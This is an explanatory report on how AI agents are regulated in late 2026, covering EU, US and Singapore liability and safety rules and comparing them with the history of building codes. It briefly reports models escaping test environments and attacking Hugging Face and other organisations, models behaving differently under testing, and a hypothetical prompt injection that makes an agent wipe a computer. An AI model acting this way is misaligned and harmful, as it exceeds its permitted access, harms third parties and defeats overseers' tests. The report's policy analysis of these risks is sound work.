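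The Bill has not become law. It passed its first reading on 2 July, and MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026) invited comments until 15 November, by which time a change of Parliament was under way. Under New Zealand Legislation's *Constitution Amendment Act 2005* (2005), bills lapse when a Parliament is dissolved, but the next Parliament can reinstate them. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported that final results on 27 November left the governing coalition without a majority and dependent on the small Opportunity Party. Chapman's *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (2026) reported that the parties were still negotiating on 1 December, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government unlikely before the new year. If the new Parliament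 revives the Bill and passes it unchanged, proportionate liability will apply only to work that councils approve at least a year after it becomes law. Until then, a council found liable alongside a bankrupt builder can still have to pay all the damages.

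## The rules that apply to AI agents in December 2026

Companies that sell AI agents in the European Union will soon be subject to joint and several liability, the rule that New Zealand's councils want to escape. It is part of a directive that applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Most of the other new laws that apply to agents are management-based and mainly concern the general-purpose models that agents run on. Most detailed technical rules for agents are voluntary guidance.

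### Liability for defective agents in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law that left it unclear what counted as a product. Software now counts, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. After the harm, a court decides whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

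Somebody harmed by an agent will rarely know what went wrong inside it, so the court can make the company disclose its evidence once a claim looks plausible. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose it, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any presumption.

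Agents sometimes do things that their developers didn't expect. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. But a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might argue that no known test would have shown that its agent deletes files in certain rare conditions. Each published incident weakens that argument, because other developers then know what to test for. Member states may rule out this defence for particular kinds of product.

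The directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sends a wrong command to a heater, which burns someone | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Ruins a laptop that the owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes, because the owner doesn't use it exclusively for work |
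| Deletes files that the owner uses for both | No, because the directive excludes data with any professional use |
| Pays the wrong person from the user's account | No, because the user has lost only money |
| Breaks into a company's servers | No, because companies can't claim |

Wrong payments and break-ins seem to be among the more likely harms from an agent, and the directive covers neither. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Victims of such losses must rely on their contract or on national negligence law.

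Where the directive does apply, companies have few ways to pass the loss back to the victim. A contract can't exclude liability, and a warning label doesn't make a defective product safe. If one firm made the model and another built the agent, and both are liable, the victim can recover everything from either. An outsider's contribution to the harm also doesn't reduce what a company owes. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a web page that trick an agent into wiping its user's family computer. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to trick, its maker owes the full amount.

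The directive doesn't require developers to buy insurance. If every liable company is insolvent, a member state may choose to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market.

An agent that was on sale before the directive applied stays under the 1985 law unless somebody modifies it substantially. One test for a substantial modification is whether it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Developers often replace the model behind an agent, so courts will probably have to decide which replacements make it a new product.

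### The AI liability directive that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022. It would have helped victims who had to prove fault, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that the fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

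Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, and said everyone would hold the charger's manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already gives Europe a full set of rules.

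The revised product directive already covers a defective agent that burns down a house, so the charger isn't the best example. Van Sparrentak's case is stronger for testing and development, which she wants a liability law to cover. Under the product directive, a company can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Kokalari's reply doesn't deal with this problem, because the fines that the Commission can impose on developers under the AI Act don't compensate victims.

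The idea also has some support outside the left. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the Parliament, discuss the harder question of how to divide responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI product. A new directive would have to settle this for cases where one firm trains a model, a second builds an agent with it and a third lets the agent use its customer database.

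### Negligence and product liability in the United States

State law governs most claims over AI agents in the United States. California's general rule is that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a 2025 bill. The rule covers a developer who releases an agent without reasonable testing, and a shop owner who gives an agent the company's bank password and leaves it unsupervised.

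California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. Under it, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some developers had tried that argument.

AB 316 stops defendants in California from blaming the agent instead of themselves, but leaves their other defences. They can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another party. Foreseeability could matter a lot for agents, because a developer might still have a defence if no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to act as it did. The European directive looks stricter on this point, because unexpected behaviour doesn't by itself excuse the manufacturer.

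California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and proportionate liability to pain and distress. A model developer that is partly at fault could therefore have to pay all of a victim's medical bills if the firm that built the agent is bankrupt.

American product liability, which often doesn't require proof of carelessness, is less settled for software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was preliminary and about a chatbot, so it is only weak evidence of how courts will treat agents. In most states, people also have difficulty recovering purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. American and European product liability therefore have a similar gap when an agent loses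 money without hurting anyone.

### The European AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

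The heaviest duties in force apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model's autonomy and its ability to use tools can help decide whether it belongs in this group. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes deliberately trying to make it misbehave
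- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- keep the model and the computers it runs on adequately secure.

These duties are mostly management-based, and the law doesn't fix how much risk may remain. Until Europe has a common technical standard, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, and those that don't must demonstrate "alternative adequate means". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code by May 2026, but Meta had not. Companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

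The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that they do so properly. The developer must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture". An official can check fairly easily whether somebody holds each responsibility, but it is much harder to judge whether the culture is healthy.

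The code lists methods for making networks of agents safer, such as ways to identify the model behind an agent and tools that monitor for incidents. These are only examples of mitigations, so a developer can comply without using any of them.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

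The detailed rules for evaluations seem designed to stop a developer from controlling what the evaluators see. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for any access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's source code and *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. It can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. When choosing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous twelve months. An expert who has worked for a developer isn't automatically excluded, which may be sensible given how few people can evaluate such models.

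A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. But in urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if the evidence, at first sight, points to a breach and a risk of serious damage.

Using these powers requires staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since added to the office's work by giving it sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office will therefore supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority will normally supervise one that a start-up builds on the same model.

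The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced two tools that can help find breaches, one for complaints from the public and another for whistleblowers who work with AI developers.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first major use of these powers concerns agents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

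Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the investigations could open that month or slip to January. Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies here, because the incidents took place during tests, and the text gives them good grounds. Article 2(8), which the AI evaluation company Apollo Research quotes in a memorandum, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The preamble confirms that this includes research aimed at making a product. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

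Other provisions are hard to reconcile with such a broad exemption. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development. Under Recital 114, developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The Act couldn't require this if it exempted everything before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

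One way to reconcile these texts is to read the duties as beginning when a developer releases a model, but then also covering the evaluations it should have done beforehand. If a developer released a model that had escaped during testing, the Commission could then use the escape as evidence that the developer had assessed the model's risks badly. It would have a much weaker case over a model that was never released.

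Two narrower arguments might also help the Commission. Apollo Research argues that the Act can start to apply once a company releases a system to its own staff. The Commission could then more easily apply the Act to an escape during everyday work inside the company than to one during an experiment. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for planned tests outside the laboratory, so it probably doesn't fit an accidental escape, even if the agent breaks into Hugging Face.

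If the exemption covers these incidents, the AI Act doesn't apply at the stage when developers know least about what a new agent will do. The victims would then have to rely on national liability law and computer misuse laws.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is also management-based. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The plan has to include risks from the company's own use of its models, so the law covers at least some dangers that arise before a public release.

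Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of euros a company might owe under the AI Act. The requirement that developers publish their safety plans may influence them more than the fine, because employees, journalists and rival companies can compare what a developer promised with what it did.

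New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows much the same pattern but is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under both state laws and the AI Act, a company can be in breach without harming anyone, for example by reporting an incident late.

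### Rules that name specific controls

The clearest prescriptive rules in force in Europe concern disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, an AI system that talks to people has had to tell them that it isn't human, and AI-generated content has to carry marks that software can detect. The Commission's final guidelines on these rules include wording aimed at agents, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. A regulator can check disclosure by starting a conversation with the agent, but disclosure doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes such as deleting the wrong file.

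The AI Act will prescribe more for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These systems will have to keep logs automatically, and people will have to be able to oversee and stop them. The requirements would probably apply to an agent that screens job applications but not to one that books holidays.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Orrick attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards*, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. Without a standard, a company knows that it must keep logs but has to work out for itself how much detail will satisfy an inspector. The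 Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and older product laws, so that companies don't have to follow two sets.

In the United States, work on technical standards for agents has started with identity and security. NIST, the national standards agency, asked for public comments on the security of agents in January 2026 and announced an initiative on agent standards the following month. One of its centres also published a proposal on how to identify agents and control what they may access. If an agent ordered 10,000 chairs, the supplier would want to know whose agent it was and whether that person had authorised it to spend so much. A log linked to the agent's identity could show whose it was, and a record of its permissions could show how much it was allowed to spend. Private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance unless a law,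 a contract or a regulator requires it.

Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting which tools and data an agent can use, giving agents identities that can be traced to a responsible person, requiring human approval at important steps, and monitoring agents in use. These steps are practical enough that a small company could start on them without waiting for further standards. But the framework is voluntary, so no official checks whether companies follow it or penalizes those that don't.

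Private certification gives some companies a commercial reason to adopt such controls. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard for agents that combines specific safeguards with outside testing. The company also links certification to insurance, so an insurer may lose money if a certified agent causes harm. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that many AI companies cite, applies to a company's system for managing AI and doesn't involve testing any particular agent.

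Permissions, logs and identity therefore appear mostly in voluntary documents. The main exception is the logging requirement for high-risk systems, which doesn't apply yet.

### Is there a measurable limit on what an agent does?

None of the laws and frameworks described here sets a numerical limit on an agent's behaviour, such as the earlier example of at most one unauthorised payment in a million tasks. A developer whose agent makes one in every thousand tasks might lose its customers, but that rate alone wouldn't break any of these rules.

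The laws do contain many numbers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition identifies the disasters a developer has to consider, but doesn't set how unlikely they must be. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which companies the law covers, and the 15-day deadline determines how quickly they must report.

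Developers set some measurable limits for themselves. The European code of practice asks them to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, and to decide in advance which levels they will accept. Regulators can then ask whether a company kept to its own limits. But two companies can choose different limits and both comply, and a cautious company that sets a strict limit is more likely to break it.

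A few provisions state a required result in general terms. The duty to keep a model "adequately" secure is a functional requirement, and so is the rule that high-risk systems must eventually achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this and those where such output is foreseeable and reproducible because they lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. It is probably the closest of these rules to a performance standard, and a regulator can try to produce the banned images before anyone is harmed. But it covers what a system generates, not what an agent does with a bank account or a password, and it doesn't specify how often a safeguard must work to count as effective.

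The table sorts the main rules by type:

| Rule | Type | What it requires | Who checks | What follows a breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Liability | Pay for injury and for damage to private property or data | Courts, after the harm | Compensation | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| EU AI liability directive | Liability | Would have made fault easier to prove | – | – | Withdrawn in 2025 |
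| California negligence law with AB 316 | Liability | Take ordinary care; no defence that the AI acted autonomously | Courts, after the harm | Damages | AB 316 in force since January |
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Management-based | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The developer, then the AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal from sale | Enforceable since August |
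| SB 53 | Management-based | Publish a safety plan and follow it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| RAISE Act | Management-based | Much the same, with faster reports | An office in New York's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Due to start in January 2027 |
| AI Act transparency rules | Prescriptive | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark generated content | The AI Office and national authorities | Fines | In force since August |
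| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Mostly prescriptive and management-based | Keep logs, allow human oversight, manage risks | Mostly the developer, with outside assessment in some cases | Fines | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Singapore's framework and NIST's work | Prescriptive guidance | Limit permissions, identify agents, keep records | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Nothing | Voluntary |
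| AIUC-1 | Private standard, mostly prescriptive | Adopt listed safeguards and pass outside tests | Private auditors | Loss of the certificate | Voluntary |
| AI Act ban on certain sexual images | Closest to a performance standard | Prevent the output with effective safeguards | The AI Office and national authorities | Fines | In force since 2 December |
| Numerical limit on an agent's actions | Performance standard | – | – | – | None among these rules |

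## Which building regime do the rules for AI agents resemble?

The rules for AI agents can plausibly be compared with builder liability, with a performance code that has no tests, with England's safety cases after Grenfell, or with London just before Parliament prescribed brick. Each comparison suggests a different next step. If agents are at the liability stage, lawmakers should probably consider compulsory insurance. If London in 1667 is the better match, they should write some simple rules now.

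### Liability: harm first, then the courts

Anyone can release an AI agent without an official's permission. If the agent does damage, a court decides afterwards who pays, much as under Babylonian builder liability. Western governments have usually treated new technology this way. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) describes "technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the few exceptions.

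Courts could make liability for agents fairly strict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will argue they couldn't have foreseen an injury because the exact chain of events was new, complex or obscure. It argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. Similarly, a builder who leaves out a beam can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted which guest would be under the ceiling when it fell.

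Lawsuits can also give voluntary guidance some force. Nair (2026) reports in *NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary* that plaintiffs' lawyers already treat NIST's unfinished standards for agents as binding. If judges agree, a company that ignores the guidance could lose a lawsuit without breaking any regulation.

The rules for AI agents resembled builder liability more closely a few years ago. Already in 2023, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* described the consensus behind after-the-fact rules as dissolving, and the largest developers now have duties under the AI Act and SB 53 that apply before anyone is hurt. Liability also protects an agent's victims less than it protects French homeowners, because the European directive requires no insurance and does not cover wrong payments or break-ins. Liability is still the main way for victims to get compensation, but it no longer describes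 how governments supervise the largest developers.

### Requirements without an agreed test

The AI Act's requirement for "adequate" security resembles England's requirement that walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". England at least had fire tests and official guidance, though some were bad, whereas the European standards meant to explain the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are late.

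Developers' own proposals have a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed regulatory regime is much more specific about overriding other laws than about how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing, and most of what would make the regime work doesn't exist yet.

Filling that gap may be harder for AI than for buildings. The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* points out that a system has to be checked against a specification, so somebody has to write one first. The test result then has to apply outside the laboratory. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses the example of car crashes. A car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand what causes the damage. AI has no comparable theory, so a model can pass a test and still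 behave dangerously in daily use.

That contrast makes building tests look slightly better than they are, since the committee that drew the standard furnace curve had no measurements of real building fires. But a wall that lasts two hours in the furnace will also last one, whereas a model that resists a sophisticated trick may still fail against a simple one.

Most of the new AI laws don't require a result, which is the bigger problem with this comparison. Grenfell's walls broke the law because they spread fire, regardless of the certificates. A developer that wrote a proper plan and followed it hasn't necessarily broken SB 53 if its agent causes a disaster. A performance code without tests therefore describes only a few clauses well, such as those on security and accuracy, and perhaps where some proposals would lead.

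### Management-based rules and the English safety case

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the fullest argument for management-based regulation of AI. By "guardrails" it means fixed rules that specify a design or a required level of performance. Such rules work only if the regulator can generalise about a fairly stable group of products whose dangers have known causes. But AI tools range from cancer screening to film recommendation, and people use general-purpose models for whatever they can think of.

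A fixed rule can also miss its target. If a law bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could stop the developer from finding out. Coglianese and Crum would prefer a "leash", their name for management-based regulation, which would require the firm to keep testing the system and revising its safety plan. This approach gives the firm flexibility, but it only works while somebody oversees the firm.

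Coglianese and Crum's examples include a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't work out what she was, and the human backup driver was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Lawmakers could have required night tests themselves only if they had foreseen the problem before the company did.

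There is some evidence that planning rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies linking them to less toxic air pollution in American states and fewer foodborne illnesses. But pollution and food poisoning happen often enough for a firm to see whether its plan is working. A firm trying to prevent a rare disaster gets no such feedback until it is too late, which was also the problem with New Zealand's walls.

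England's safety case for tall blocks is the closest counterpart in building regulation, and the AI Act asks for something similar from the developers of the most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a safety case gives the work to the people who know the system best, and that it adapts better than specific rules when the technology changes. It also warns that a weak case can pass because the review is subjective, that outsiders may not see enough of the case to judge the regulator's work, and that regulators who never have to write detailed rules may develop less expertise of their own.

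But the comparison with England leaves out two differences. An English developer needs approval before people move into a tall residential building, while AI developers can release a model without the AI Office's approval. England also added safety cases to a system that already had fire ratings, standard designs and a ban on combustible cladding. A tower's safety case can cite the rating of its fire doors, but an AI developer has far fewer agreed ratings to cite and relies more on tests it designed itself.

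Firms therefore need independent oversight. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may just "go through the motions". *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) discusses the same criticism of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems but need independent standard-setting and auditing.

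American policy seems to be going only part of the way. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it in many respects as a path towards self-regulation. After Grenfell, self-regulation should be less reassuring, because without outside auditors the company judges its own compliance.

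### Earlier proposals for a building code for software

The computer scientist Carl Landwehr proposed a building code for software in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code* (Communications of the ACM, 2015). He compared the world's computer systems to a medieval firetrap. Companies were hiring more and more security staff, whom he likened to firefighters, while programmers kept building new firetraps. One of his examples was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that apparently went unnoticed for more than two years. The cause was an ordinary programming mistake, a missing check on how much memory the program could read.

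Landwehr wanted the industry to draft the code, perhaps with support from insurers, and governments to adopt it later. Inspectors would look for evidence that automatic tools had found no known types of flaw, and that the programmers had used safer languages. He wanted to leave out anything that required long expert review, because there would never be enough reviewers. The code wouldn't stop a determined attacker with plenty of resources, but it would remove the best-known weaknesses.

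He then tried the idea in particular industries. Landwehr (2015), in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda For Medical Device*, reports on an attempt to draft a code for medical device software, and Landwehr and Valdes (2017), in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda for Power System*, report on a similar attempt for electricity systems. Working one industry at a time makes sense because different industries need different codes, just as houses and bridges do.

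Broniatowski and Simons extend the comparison to large social media and AI systems in TRAILS's *A Building Code for Digital Infrastructures*. They want companies to disclose how a system's design is likely to affect its behaviour, install the equivalent of an aircraft's black box, and admit independent inspectors. They argue that making platforms easier to sue changes who is liable after a tragedy but doesn't prevent the tragedy. This somewhat underrates liability, because fear of paying claims led French insurers to start demanding inspections. Broniatowski and Simons also argue that meeting a standard should protect a firm from liability, which would be risky if the standard proved as poor as Class 0.

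Others have used building codes to argue against a general law on AI. An opinion article in The Spectator Australia notes that houses have wiring rules and toasters have safety rules, but there is no electricity code for the whole economy. It argues for regulating the uses of AI in the same way. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center (2026), makes the related point that discussions of AI safety treat the technology as a whole system when it is only a component.

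Snover's distinction is particularly useful for agents. The model is more like the brick, and the building is the model together with the passwords, tools and bank accounts connected to it. An agent can be unsafe even if its model is sound, and an inspector who looks only at the model won't know whether the agent can spend $50 or $5 million.

Building codes deserve more attention as a precedent for regulating AI. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for American regulators worth studying and ranked the Environmental Protection Agency highest. But they covered only federal agencies, not the states and cities that adopt building codes.

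### The eve of prescription

Parliament banned timber inside chimney flues in 1667, without a theory of combustion. People arguably know enough about some failures of agents to write similar rules. An agent shouldn't have access to a bank account it doesn't need, and someone should be able to find out afterwards what it did and on whose behalf. Singapore's framework and NIST's work already cover much of this. AIUC-1, the private standard linked to insurance, closely resembles the American insurers' model building code of 1905.

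In September 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Nair (2026) describes as the first federal bill to mandate specific NIST security standards for agents.

Even Coglianese and Crum accept narrow rules of this kind. A law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when somebody asks how to harm themselves, and an AI braking system should have to pass the same test as any other brakes. But they reject relying on such rules for AI as a whole.

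The insurers' code also shows that prescriptive rules can take a long time to arrive, since few cities had enacted it unchanged more than a decade later. One reason, according to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), is that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly. If they leave this to industry, the paper argues, private companies end up making choices about values that the public should control. It proposes a market of private regulators that governments would license and AI companies would have to pay. New Zealand's private building certifiers show what could go wrong if those regulators compete by being lenient.

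Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more comfortable with industry's role. They concede that companies could capture the standard-writing process, but think voluntary standards written by companies, academics and civil society can keep up with the technology better than government rules. They also point out that developers can learn little about what to build from abstract principles alone.

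Simple rules can fail too. If a rule requires someone to approve 200 payments a day, that person will probably stop reading them. So the case for prescriptive rules is good for limits that software can enforce by itself, such as a spending cap, and weaker for limits that depend on a person paying attention.

### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with general principles for the most advanced AI, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level. Regulators would closely monitor how developers comply, possibly from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and quickly build their own expertise. More specific rules would replace the principles as good practice emerged. Some rules are possible from the start, such as those on what information developers must report.

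This depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's, that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

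New Zealand's experience shows the risk of relying on regulators to judge practices. Its councils only had to assess designs, not invent them, and they still approved thousands of walls that rotted. Schuett and colleagues partly answer this concern, because the regulator they propose would supervise only a few companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. An official can get to know ten companies much better than a small council can know every unusual wall. But far more firms build agents on top of those companies' models, and many of them are too small to handle much legal uncertainty, so simple rules would be useful to them sooner.

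English building law went in the opposite direction, from prescriptive rules to functional requirements, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that American nuclear regulation also moved from rules towards principles. This is less damaging to their proposal than it looks, because London started with a familiar material, whereas AI regulators are starting with an unfamiliar technology. Individual building rules have also often moved from general to specific. For example, "fire-resisting" was vague until a furnace test defined it, and many of Australia's one-off designs later became standard specifications.

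Coglianese and Crum would probably expect less change, because they think AI is so varied that it will always need a leash. Both views could be right, since models may remain too varied for detailed rules long after everyone agrees on how an agent should log a payment.

### Where buildings and agents differ

Landwehr himself warned in *A Building Code for Building Code* that a metaphor can blind people to the reality it describes. Buildings and agents differ in several ways that affect which kind of rule will work.

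Tables of wall thickness stayed useful for decades because bricks hardly changed, but developers replace AI models within months. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises regulators for treating AI as a stable object. A rule that specified how to train a model could be out of date before it took effect, whereas a spending limit enforced by the bank works the same way whichever model is behind the agent. This is a good reason to prescribe the controls around the model and use management-based rules for the model itself.

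Agents' short service lives also limit what people can learn from experience. Suppose an agent does a million tasks a day and its developer replaces the model after 100 days. A failure that happens once in a million tasks will occur about 100 times in that period, but one that happens once in a billion has only about a 10% chance of occurring at all.

**Agents that run the same model share its faults.** If each of 100,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of a fault that would cause $10,000 of damage, about 1,000 will fail and an insurer can plan to pay out $10 million. If they all run the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of having the fault, the average loss is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. Insurers faced the same problem with city fires, and it is a strong reason not to rely on liability alone.

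A software company can often correct every copy of an AI agent with one update, whereas New Zealand's leaky houses had to be repaired one at a time. Lawmakers can therefore tolerate more mistakes by agents when the damage is small and reversible. However, an update can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Commercial Observer's *It's Time to Treat New York's AI Building Systems* proposes outside audits of high-risk AI in buildings before people move in and again after major updates, an approach that would suit many agents too.

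Unlike a fire, someone attacking an agent can search for weak points, trying thousands of wordings and reusing the one that works. An agent's low failure rate in normal use is therefore little evidence that it will withstand an attack. This strengthens the case for limiting what agents can access, because an attacker can't trick an agent into emptying a payroll account it can't reach.

**Some models behave differently when they are being tested.** Building materials do not, so Grenfell, where the manufacturers adapted to the tests, is only a partial precedent. The problem is worst for performance standards, because they depend on the test being representative.

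**Software is easier to inspect than buildings.** A company can record everything an agent does and repeat a test thousands of times. In *Automated Compliance*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without help, which would ease Landwehr's worry about a shortage of reviewers. This lowers the cost of every rule that involves checking. But an AI inspector that runs on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots.

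### Which comparison fits which rule

| Part of the rules | Closest building counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability and negligence | French builder liability before insurance became compulsory in 1978 | One flaw can cause thousands of claims at once |
| AI Act duties for the most capable models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | England's safety cases | No approval before release, and few agreed tests to cite |
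| "Adequate" security and "appropriate" accuracy | England's requirement that walls adequately resist the spread of fire | Technical standards are still missing or late |
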